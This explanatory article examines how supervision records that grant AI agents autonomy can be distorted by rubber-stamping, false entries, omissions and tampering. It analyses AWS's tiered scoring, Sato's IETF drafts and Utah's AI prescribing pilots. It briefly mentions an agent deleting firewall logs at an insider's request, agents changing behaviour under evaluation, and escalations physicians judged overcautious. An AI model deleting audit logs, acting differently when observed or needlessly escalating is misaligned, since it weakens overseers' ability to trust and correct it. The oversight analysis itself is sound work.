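# Keeping supervision records honest when AI agents earn autonomy from them

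## How an AI agent earns permissions from a supervision record

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. It may run commands, send messages or pay out money, depending on which tools its operator (the organisation running it) has connected. Operators commonly start an agent under close supervision, where a person, the supervisor, approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. Software stores these decisions in a supervision record. If the record stays good for long enough, the operator lets the agent carry out some of those actions without asking.

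The arrangement works only if the record is true. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it can produce the same entries as one who examines every case and finds nothing wrong.

### Agents, permissions and the reasons for starting small

The definition of an agent by its tools follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents in much the same way. A simple chatbot that answers questions about a shop's returns policy does not meet this definition, because the language model does not control how a task is carried out.

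In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), permissions govern which actions an agent may perform on a user's behalf. The conditions on those actions matter as much as the list itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, how far it can decide when and how to act. For example, a shop can give an agent the refund tool and still require a person to approve every refund. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement. In the strictest, a person directs and approves every step. In the second, a person approves significant steps, and in the third, only critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, nobody approves the agent's actions, though people may audit them afterwards.

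Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. An operator can therefore promote an agent by removing the approval step, without changing the agent itself.

Operators begin with supervision because they know little about how an agent will behave with their own customers and systems. OpenAI considers human intervention especially important early in deployment, when it reveals failures and unusual cases. It also advises human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries similarly advise increasing access and autonomy in phases and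 withdrawing them after failures. How strictly to control an action depends largely on whether it can be undone. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) want stricter control over sending an email than over drafting one.

Supervision is expensive, so operators have good reason to want less of it. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and tests five commercial agents. It notes that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. In the tests, ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action under a permissions policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance.

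Left to themselves, people loosen control over an agent as they gain experience with it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with fewer than 50 sessions let it run on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Anthropic reads this as a gradual build-up of trust, but allows that some users may have been changing a default setting that did not suit them. These users did not need a record of the agent's performance to change the setting. An organisation that answers for other people's money or data needs firmer grounds, and some developers have made this a principle. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes an agent system for scientific computing, states that "Autonomy must follow evidence". Its agent can freely read files and edit the user's own workflow directories, but every workflow it submits needs approval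 before it runs. Before the developers let a class of actions run unattended, they want evidence that the agent performs it reliably without human correction.

### From one refund to a standing permission

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. A customer writes that his kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for his £64 back. The agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and proposes a full refund. The refund tool holds the request until a supervisor decides.

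The supervisor sees the proposal on her screen beside the email, the photograph and the order. She opens the photograph, finds the crack, checks the price and clicks "approve". The money goes out and the software logs the approval. In the next case the agent has included a delivery charge that the policy excludes, so she lowers the amount, and the software logs a correction.

The shop has a promotion rule, a condition the record must meet before an agent gains permissions or loses supervision. Under this rule, the agent may pay refunds under £100 by itself if a supervisor rejected or changed no more than four of the latest 200 proposals for refunds of that size. After some weeks, the record meets the condition and a manager signs the change. The agent then pays these refunds without waiting for the supervisor, who still reviews larger ones.

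Real rules differ in what they require. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a scheme that scores each agent on its latest 50 actions and starts every new agent in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) combines a low correction rate with a recorded human authorisation, so the agent cannot promote itself.

### What an entry has to contain

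The shop could keep its count with entries that said only "refund approved", but nobody could use them to check whether the count meant anything. An entry needs seven pieces of information to serve as evidence.

- The action, exactly as the agent proposed it: £64, to this customer, for this order. A summary such as "complaint resolved" does not even show whether the case belongs among the refunds under £100.
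- The agent's version, including its model, instructions and tools. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy, and a certificate would lapse when the agent's technical specification or its working environment changed. The same reasoning applies to entries. Two hundred good refunds by last month's version are weak evidence about a version that the shop installed yesterday.
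- What the supervisor saw. If the photograph failed to load and the screen showed only the agent's description of a crack, she approved the description.
- Who decided, and whether it was a person. Michael and Roesner found that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asked users for approval by default but also appeared to use AI reviewers to clear some actions automatically. Such a clearance should never sit in the record as a supervisor's approval.
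- When: both the moment the proposal appeared and the moment of the decision. The gap between them gives at least a rough idea of whether anyone could have read the email.
- The decision, with room for more than yes or no. The supervisor who struck out the delivery charge neither rejected the refund nor accepted it as it stood, and a form with two buttons would turn her correction into an approval.
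- The later outcome. The customer sends the kettle back and the warehouse finds it intact, or he writes again because the money never came. This information arrives weeks afterwards, so the software should add it to the entry and leave the original decision as it was.

The outcome needs particular care, since it is the only item on the list that can show that the supervisor was wrong. It is also the easiest to lose, because in many companies a warehouse report would be stored in a different system from the approvals, and somebody would have to connect the two.

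Storing more data does not make up for leaving out these seven things. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long reasoning chains and large amounts of contextual data produce very large logs that are often repetitive and loosely structured, and that people struggle to extract anything meaningful from them.

### Four ways the record goes wrong

The most common failure is a rubber-stamp approval, which the supervisor gives without examining the action. Tiredness is enough to cause one. By late afternoon she has cleared ninety proposals, nearly all of them correct, and she approves the ninety-first, a refund, without opening the photograph, which shows a different kettle. The entry is accurate, since she did approve the refund at 16:52 under her own name, but it carries no information about the action's quality.

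Suppose the agent gets 10 of its 200 refunds wrong. A careful supervisor catches nine of them, which exceeds the shop's limit of four corrections, so supervision continues. A tired supervisor catches only three, so the agent passes and the shop stops checking it, even though it made the same 10 errors. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their own promotion rule, because a low correction rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They therefore want operators to monitor the reviewer's engagement too.

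A false entry states something untrue, such as that a review took place when it didn't. Suppose the shop's form has a box marked "photograph checked against order". On Friday the queue has to be empty by five, so the supervisor ticks the box for forty refunds she has not opened, or a colleague clears them under her login while she is at lunch. This usually takes dishonesty, though often petty, because somebody knows the statement is untrue. But if the shop merges the tick and the approval into a single button, "checked and approved", a tired supervisor who approves a refund without checking the photograph makes a false statement without intending to lie.

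Unfavourable cases can also go missing from the record. For example, the agent proposes a £90 refund on an order that the shop has already refunded. The supervisor closes the proposal without rejecting it and settles the matter with the customer by phone. Because the software doesn't log closed proposals, the agent's mistake goes unrecorded. Every entry in the record is still true and comes from a real review, but the agent looks better than it is. The supervisor may be dishonestly protecting the agent's score, or she may be tired and taking the quickest route. Cases can also go missing through no fault of hers, if the software logs only refunds that went through.

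Finally, someone can alter an entry after the supervisor has made it. For example, a staff member with database access might change two rejections to approvals a week before the manager looks at the count. Apart from accidents such as a botched transfer between systems, this takes intent, but it does not always take database skills. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends keeping agents where they have no write access to logs. Sealing the shop's record against changes would prevent such tampering, but it would not correct the supervisor's approval of the wrong kettle.

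### Why errors matter more in this record

A shop usually finds errors in its stock records at the next stocktake, which happens whatever the records contain, but a supervision record has no similar check. Once the count meets the rule, the supervisor stops seeing small refunds, and her reviews were the shop's main way of catching the agent's mistakes. If the shop handles 300 small refunds a week and the agent gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it makes 15 wrong payments a week. The log shows no corrections because nobody is reviewing the refunds, and a manager in a hurry could mistake that for good conduct.

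Mistakes in the record also tend to last longer when they favour the agent. If a new supervisor rejects refunds that the policy allows, the agent stays under supervision, and further entries give somebody a chance to notice the mistake. But when the record overrates the agent, supervision ends, and no new entries come in to reveal the mistake. Later outcomes only partly correct for this, because a customer who receives too little will probably complain, but one who receives £64 for a kettle he dropped himself will not.

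Some of the evidence on experienced users is more reassuring. In Claude Code, people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of its turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent, although they also used automatic approval more. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring and argues that good oversight does not require approving every action. That may well be right for programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic cautions that the shift from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower, or take another form, where checking an answer needs the same expertise as producing it. A programmer is also usually waiting for the result, whereas a shop has to pay someone to inspect a £64 refund.

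When a shop stops checking a human clerk's refunds, she still has a job and a reputation to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives as people do, and concludes that current evidence must keep justifying whatever authority they hold. Even an accurate record covers only what the agent did while someone was checking, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during evaluations.

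Bad entries can also shape the agent's behavior. In Weber and Taneja's system, each human acceptance or correction becomes a stored preference that steers later outputs. These preferences have a weight of 1.0, while comparisons by an automatic scorer had a weight of 0.35 in their pilot. If a tired supervisor approved a mistake without checking, that approval would also get a weight of 1.0, and the agent would use the mistake as an example of good work.

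IMDA asks organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May 2026 added case studies on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. The shop would have to do this audit before that Tuesday, while the supervisor is still reviewing small refunds and someone can check how she does it.

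## Rules that turn log entries into permissions

The shop's promotion rule allowed no more than four corrections in the latest 200 refunds. Two designs published in 2026 use more complex calculations. One is a template that AWS offers its customers, and the other is a proposal for an internet standard. Both use supervisors' decisions to calculate the agent's score, so the way a supervisor works can change which permissions the agent gets.

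### Fifty actions and four tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a 2026 post on its architecture blog, describes a score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's latest 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five measures. Accuracy (whether the agent completed its tasks correctly) counts for 25 per cent. Safety (whether it kept to its limits and permitted tools), consistency (whether it used tools in its usual pattern) and compliance (whether it gave reasons before acting and respected guardrails) count for 20 per cent each. Efficiency, which falls with needless retries, counts for 15 per cent. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

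| Tier | Score | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | none, every agent starts here | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with audits only afterwards |

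Promotion is slow because the agent's score must stay above the entry threshold for the whole window of 50 actions. The agent loses its tier when its score falls five points below that threshold. This gap keeps an agent near the threshold from repeatedly gaining and losing the tier. The agent also drops immediately if its safety measure falls below a separate minimum, or if the software detects an injection attack, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in the material it reads. AWS added the safety minimum because high scores on other measures could otherwise hide a dangerous weakness.

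Most of the inputs come from software that checks each tool call before the call runs, looking for things like passwords in the request or an unusual choice of tool. An agent that fails after claiming high confidence loses points at twice the normal rate.

### What a caught error costs the agent

Supervisors affect the score through their rejections. The share of proposed actions they reject sets a ceiling on the safety measure, so if they reject 30 per cent, safety cannot exceed 70. This seems sensible, since a supervisor who keeps saying no has probably seen something wrong. But the rejection rate depends on two quantities: the agent's error rate, *e*, which is the share of its actions that are wrong, and the supervisor's detection rate, *d*, which is the share of those wrong actions that she catches. If she reviews every action and never rejects a good one, then:

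ceiling on safety = 100 × (1 − *e* × *d*)

Suppose the agent gets 10 per cent of its actions wrong. A supervisor who catches every error rejects 10 per cent of the actions, and the ceiling is 90. If the supervisor catches only 13.6 per cent of the errors, the rejection rate falls to 1.36 per cent and the ceiling rises to 98.6. A much better agent, which gets 1.36 per cent of its actions wrong, would have the same ceiling under a supervisor who catches every error.

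The short window makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. With 50 actions in the window, each rejection lowers the ceiling by two points. If errors fall at random, about half of the careless supervisor's windows will contain no rejections, leaving the ceiling at 100. This would happen in roughly one in 200 of the careful supervisor's windows.

The ceiling applies only to safety, which makes up a fifth of the overall score. If the other four measures were perfect, the agent could score 98 under the careful supervisor and 99.7 under the careless one, qualifying for the top tier either way. Even an agent with almost one action in five rejected could reach the 96 points that full access requires, though its accuracy score would probably fall too if the operator can measure accuracy without relying on the same supervisor. Rejections matter more for the separate safety minimum, for which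 AWS gives no figure. If an operator set it at 95, the original agent would lose its tier under the careful supervisor but keep it under the careless one.

AWS also doesn't specify the denominator of the rejection rate. In the second tier, a person approves only high-risk actions. Suppose 10 of the latest 50 actions were high-risk and the supervisor rejected three of them. The rejection rate is 30 per cent of the actions she reviewed, which caps safety at 70, or 6 per cent of all the actions the agent proposed, which caps it at 94. In the top tier, nobody approves actions beforehand, so the supervisor has nothing to reject and the cap should gradually and automatically rise to 100.

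The scheme does not score the supervisor. Every error she catches counts against the agent, but the agent's safety ceiling does not change when she misses one.

### Five scores and a signature

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a rule that keeps a person in charge of promotion. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF lists the June version as an individual draft, meaning one person's proposal that the IETF has not adopted.

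Sato scores an agent over sessions, each a bounded piece of work, using evidence from a signed log that the agent cannot edit. Each agent has five scores between 0 and 1, which normally start at 0.5.

| Score | What raises it | Weight in the average | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The agent declares high confidence and the policy software permits the action | 30% | 60 days |
| Judgment | The agent asks for human review at the right moments | 25% | 45 days |
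| Effectiveness | Sessions end with the declared goal achieved | 20% | 30 days |
| Precision | The agent rarely has to undo its own actions | 15% | 30 days |
| Adaptability | After the policy software refuses an action, the agent revises it and succeeds | 10% | 45 days |

Without new evidence, a high score loses at least half of its lead over 0.5 in each half-life, so a judgment score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days. Sato's text is contradictory about low scores, because it forbids any score to rise without new evidence but also lets low scores drift up towards 0.5 while the agent is idle. If an operator allowed this drift, an agent with poor judgment could raise its score by doing nothing.

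The software recommends a promotion when all five scores reach the operator's thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the agent has had no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the promotion, and operators cannot switch this requirement off.

Twenty sessions can contain very little evidence about judgment. In Sato's worked example, a booking agent earns a recommendation for promotion after 30 sessions with a judgment score of 0.88, although it has asked for human review only three times. Sato defines the session count as the number of sessions that contributed to a score. By that definition the count would seem to be three at most, but the example uses 30. The person who signs the promotion is impressed by one occasion when a supervisor stopped the agent after it asked for help.

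An agent can also do well on the other scores without anyone checking its work. For example, it might refund £64 for a kettle that the customer dropped himself. It declared 90 per cent confidence, the policy software permits refunds of that size, the session ends with the customer paid, and nobody reverses the payment. The agent's self-assessment and effectiveness scores go up, and its precision score doesn't fall.

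Effectiveness has the same problem as AWS's ceiling. If each session handles one refund and the supervisor ends the session when she finds a mistake, that session counts as a failure to reach the goal. With one refund in ten wrong, the agent's effectiveness would settle near 0.90 under the supervisor who catches every mistake and near 0.99 under the one who catches 13.6 per cent of them.

### An approval in under thirty seconds

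Judgment is the score most closely tied to the supervisor. When the agent itself asks for review, Sato infers from the supervisor's response whether the request was warranted. If she terminates the session, the score rises strongly, because the request presumably prevented harm. It also rises if she redirects the agent or takes some time before approving. If she approves in under 30 seconds, a default threshold that operators can change, the score falls slightly, on the assumption that the agent interrupted her for something routine.

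The penalty stops an agent from collecting credit by asking about trivial cases all day. But a quick approval looks the same in the log whether the case was trivial or the supervisor was careless. For example, the agent may notice that the photograph could show a different kettle and ask for help. If the supervisor approves after four seconds without opening the picture, the agent loses points even though it was right to ask. It would gain points if she left the request on her screen while she fetched a coffee and then approved it unread.

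Sato also records a strongly negative event against the agent if it urgently needs a decision and nobody answers in time, although whoever drew up the rota may be at fault.

At least these mistakes tend to delay promotion, whereas a careless supervisor under AWS's rule speeds it up. They can still mislead an operator choosing between agents. Sato recommends picking the agent with the best judgment score for sensitive or irreversible work, but if one agent has a slow supervisor and the other a fast one, the operator is partly comparing the supervisors. An agent that never admits doubt and never asks avoids the penalty altogether. Reviews that the operator's policy requires, such as the shop's approval of every refund, don't change the judgment score, however carefully the supervisor does them.

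Sato also shows the supervisor the agent's scores each time she has to decide. His example summary reads, "This agent has a strong behavioral track record across 30 sessions." He argues that someone who sees only the pending action cannot judge how far to trust the agent's explanation. That is a fair point about a supervisor who is new to the agent. But when the agent has asked for the review, her decision goes into the judgment score, which then appears beside the next request. A supervisor who has just read that the agent is reliable has less reason to open the photograph, and if she takes more than 30 seconds to approve, the score rises again. An operator could weaken this feedback loop by hiding the summary until she has recorded a first opinion, though the draft requires the request to include the summary.

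### A readiness score for the supervisor

A companion draft, *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), describes how requests reach people and which answers they can give. Before accepting an approval, the software tries to measure whether the supervisor is paying attention by calculating a readiness score between 0 and 1. Whether she is responding faster than her own earlier pace counts for 25 per cent of the score. The variety of her decisions, her written reasons and the length of her working session count for 20 per cent each, and signs of emotional strain count for 15 per cent.

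If the score falls below 0.40 and another warning sign appears, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the software refuses the approver's approvals for a rest period, normally 30 minutes. In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the time the approver spends on each has dropped from 45 seconds to under three, and the software blocks further approvals.

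This works for a supervisor who speeds up, but it is much weaker against one who was never careful. Suppose she has spent five seconds on every approval since her shift began. Her pace hasn't changed, so she gets the full 0.25 for response time, and she shows no strain, which adds 0.15. She gets nothing for variety or written reasons, and by the end of a long shift nothing for hours worked. Her total is exactly 0.40, and the rest period applies only below that. The log would contain warnings from earlier in the shift, but she could keep approving.

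A safeguard against sabotage creates another gap. Someone might use a compromised agent to flood a supervisor with requests and force her into a rest period. So if more than 40 per cent of the requests behind a low score came from a single agent session within 15 minutes, the software raises an alarm instead of enforcing the rest. A supervisor who watches only one agent gets all her requests from it, so she may never have to rest. This could well apply to the approver in Sato's purchasing example.

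The readiness score does not measure whether the supervisor catches errors. She can raise it by writing reasons, but the draft forbids the software to judge their quality. The draft also makes approval easier than refusal in one respect, because she must give a written safety reason to terminate a session but can usually approve an action without explanation. Sato makes an exception for medical, aviation and nuclear decisions, where the software rejects approvals given without reasons.

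Progressive Trust does not use the readiness score, so an approval from an exhausted supervisor affects the agent's judgment score like any other. The companion draft requires the software to log the readiness score with each approval. For privacy, it also requires each person's readiness data to be deleted at the end of the day unless that person agrees to longer storage, and Sato does not explain how to meet both requirements. A manager who signs a promotion after 30 sessions may therefore know a good deal about the agent but almost nothing about how closely anyone watched it. Sato leaves the distinction between genuine and nominal oversight to a later document.

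### When old entries stop counting

Even an attentive supervisor's entries describe the agent as it was when she reviewed it. Progressive Trust attaches the scores to the agent's identity, so a new identity starts a new record. But Sato has no rule that resets the scores if the operator changes the model or the prompt and keeps the identity. An agent loses half of its lead in judgment after sitting unchanged for 45 days, but it loses nothing when it receives a new model.

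AWS takes changes more seriously, and warns that an agent can be accurate on Monday and unreliable on Tuesday after a new prompt or a model update. Whenever someone changes the prompt, the configuration or the tool definitions, the new version has to pass a set of test cases with known answers. Some of these are attacks, and a single unauthorised tool call in any of them blocks the release. But AWS doesn't mention resetting the score, so a new version that passes apparently keeps the old version's tier. The short window limits the problem, because the old version's results are gone after 50 actions. At the shop's 300 small refunds a week, that takes about a day, during which the new version may be paying refunds by itself because of the old version's results.

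Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher, offers a better test in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. His test counts evidence at time *t* only if it is valid at *t* and applicable to *X*ₜ, the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is still a sound record of what it describes, and applicable if the conditions it depends on still hold.

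When the shop installs a new model, its 200 reviewed refunds stay valid but are no longer applicable. The shop should still keep them, because they would become applicable again if it went back to the old version, and they are evidence of how the supervisor worked.

Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about how easily shares could be bought and sold. If a severe market disruption makes those assumptions false, the software might lower the agent's limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. For the shop, the equivalent might be a new returns policy or a decision to start selling phones, since a £90 refund on a phone raises different questions from a refund on a cracked kettle.

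Applied strictly, this test could keep some agents under supervision forever. Weber and Taneja's agent learns from its supervisor's decisions, so it changes slightly with every review, and no two entries describe quite the same agent. Shajari proposes declaring in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, then re-examining only the evidence that a change affects. Under this rule, a new greeting in the agent's emails might not affect its refund permission, but a new model would.

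That depends on somebody listing the dependencies correctly. Prompt dependencies are hard to list because wording meant for one task may affect another, and the list may miss a model update that the supplier didn't announce. Shajari tested his software in a simulated trading setting, which shows that it can apply the rules but not that a shop would write good ones. Until there is better evidence, I expect a cautious default to serve the shop better. Any change to the model, prompt or tools would suspend the old entries until someone justifies counting them again, for instance with a passed retest and a shorter run of supervised refunds.

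### Demotion and tests with known answers

The shop's rule described only how an agent gains permissions. Both published designs improve on it by also describing how an agent loses them. When an agent's safety measure falls below the minimum, AWS immediately narrows the agent's permissions and restores its last stable version. If one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so an agent on probation cannot use a trusted agent's permissions. The software that enforces the tiers runs outside the agent's process, so it can demote the agent without the agent's cooperation.

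Sato's rule lets operators automate only the least urgent category of demotions, while a person must approve the more urgent ones. This seems backwards, since an agent that caused serious trouble at midnight could keep its level of authority until somebody woke up. Human approval makes more sense for promotions, where a delay only means some extra supervision.

A demotion also has to apply to actions already in the queue. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a number. In his example, the software authorises a trade under number 41 and queues it. Before the trade goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's limit and the number becomes 42, so a check at execution rejects the trade. Without such a check, the shop could demote its agent at noon and still pay the refunds the agent had queued at 11:55.

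AWS's most useful idea for judging an agent is to mix a small share of invented cases, with known right answers, into its live work. Software checks which tools the agent used, in what order, and whether it touched a forbidden one, so the result does not depend on the supervisor's attention. For example, if the photograph in an invented email shows the wrong kettle, the agent should not call the refund tool. The check is coarse, because a refund of £68 instead of £64 uses the same tools in the same order and would pass. AWS also does not make clear how much a failure affects the agent's tier. It keeps the results out of its production metrics, but its diagram shows them going back to the part of the system that calculates the score.

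The shop could also compare these results with the supervisor's rejection rate. If the agent fails 10 per cent of the invented cases but she rejects 1 per cent of its real proposals, either the invented cases are much harder or she is missing most of the errors. To find out which, somebody would have to recheck a sample of her approvals or plant errors in her queue.

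## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

An AI agent in Utah has handled prescription renewals since January 2026 under a scheme much like the shop's. Physicians supervise it, and once they have reviewed enough cases, the agent may send renewals to pharmacies without waiting for a physician. Utah has since signed similar agreements with other companies. The state has published the promotion rules and five months of results for the first agent.

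The pilots' legal basis is a waiver of state rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months and may then extend the arrangement. The agency that regulates the activity must also sign, which for prescriptions means the Division of Professional Licensing. Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

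### Doctronic's three phases

The first agent belongs to Doctronic, which already offered an AI health assistant and video visits with physicians. Its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The agent reads the label, checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it recommends one for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it escalates, meaning it hands the decision to a physician. The agent cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled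 substance.

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The original text applied this requirement to the first 250 patients. In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Other accounts describe these phases differently. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes 250 reviewed renewals for each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* places a 10 per cent sample in phase two.

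Both versions of the 250 threshold are correct, because the state changed the contract. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The original agreement counted patients, not prescriptions, which the FAQ does not mention. The 10 per cent sample in phase two is a mistake, because the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase and the FAQ lists no change to that requirement. Ten per cent is the maximum sample in phase three.

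The change closed a serious gap. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have freed the agent to renew antidepressants, even if no physician had ever reviewed one of its antidepressant renewals. The new rule also gives reviewers far more work. The agreement's list of permitted drugs uses at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the new rule refers to these classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list moves to phase two.

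Doctronic's contract names a "physician concordance rate", which measures how often the agent and the physicians agree, as a benchmark in every phase but sets no minimum for it. Moving to phase two requires the office's approval, so the office has to judge how much agreement is enough. The contract is an exception to the pilots as the office describes them, since a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before its supervision becomes lighter.

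### Numbers for Legion and Nolla

Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. It may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the agent advances only if the agreement rate exceeds 98 per cent. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99 per cent before review moves to monthly random samples.

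To exceed 98 per cent agreement over 250 requests, the agent needs at least 246 agreements, so a fifth disagreement would stop it from advancing. In the next 1,000 requests, it can have at most nine disagreements. These thresholds are demanding if the physicians read every case closely, but a weak agent is more likely to pass if they miss some of its errors.

Nolla Health's agent goes further than the other two because it diagnoses acne and prescribes treatments that are new to the patient. The state authorised it in October 2026. It may prescribe only from a short list of creams and gels, and it must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The state calls these exclusions hard stops. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at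 12 months from launch and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

According to the FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. Nolla can apply for the second stage only after at least 95 per cent agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". In the second stage, physicians review cases weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out. In the last stage, they audit at least 10 per cent of cases a month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second covers everyone up to the 500th, with weekly samples after that. A hundred patients would be unlikely to produce hundreds of cases, so on these numbers Nolla could finish its first stage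 without enough cases to apply for the second.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of common medicines | Psychiatric renewals | New acne prescriptions |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
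| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed | No number | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

The rule on hard stops is a useful addition because an auditor can check part of it without relying on clinical judgment. For example, if a patient's date of birth shows that she was 17, the agent should have refused her, whatever the two physicians thought of the prescription. Nolla's pilot also has a demotion rule, under which the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

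### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026, when the pilot was still in phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The first physician to look at a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. Physicians considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

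Out of 100 requests, the agent recommended renewal for 72 and escalated 28. The first physician accepted about 66 of the recommended renewals and questioned six. Physicians thought that about 19 of the escalations were necessary and nine were not. Overall, the first physician agreed with the agent in about 85 cases.

A physician can ask for a blood test without having found that the renewal would harm the patient. Doctronic also graded its early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that, after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These results are mildly reassuring, although the company did the grading and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small.

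The physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a patient's dizziness, the history would not mention it, and the physician might well approve the renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The physician could then compare the agent's account with that record.

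### How 91 per cent became 97

The state also reports a higher figure: at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed those that the first did not approve. Fierce Healthcare attributes the difference between the two figures to expected disagreement between reviewers.

The procedure could raise the figure but not lower it, because nobody took a second look at the renewals the first physician approved. In a set of 100 recommended renewals, for example, the first physician approves 91 and questions nine. If the second physician sides with the agent on six of those nine, the figure rises to 97. If she sides with the agent on none of them, it stays at 91. Physicians do disagree with each other, and some of the first physicians' requests may have been unnecessary.

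If *a* is the share that the first physician approves and *r* is the share of questioned renewals that the second physician approves, then:

final agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

The second term cannot be negative. With *a* at 0.91 and *r* at two thirds, the result is 0.97.

A symmetrical procedure would send approvals to a second physician as well. If she objected to a share *s* of them, the formula would become:

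final agreement = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

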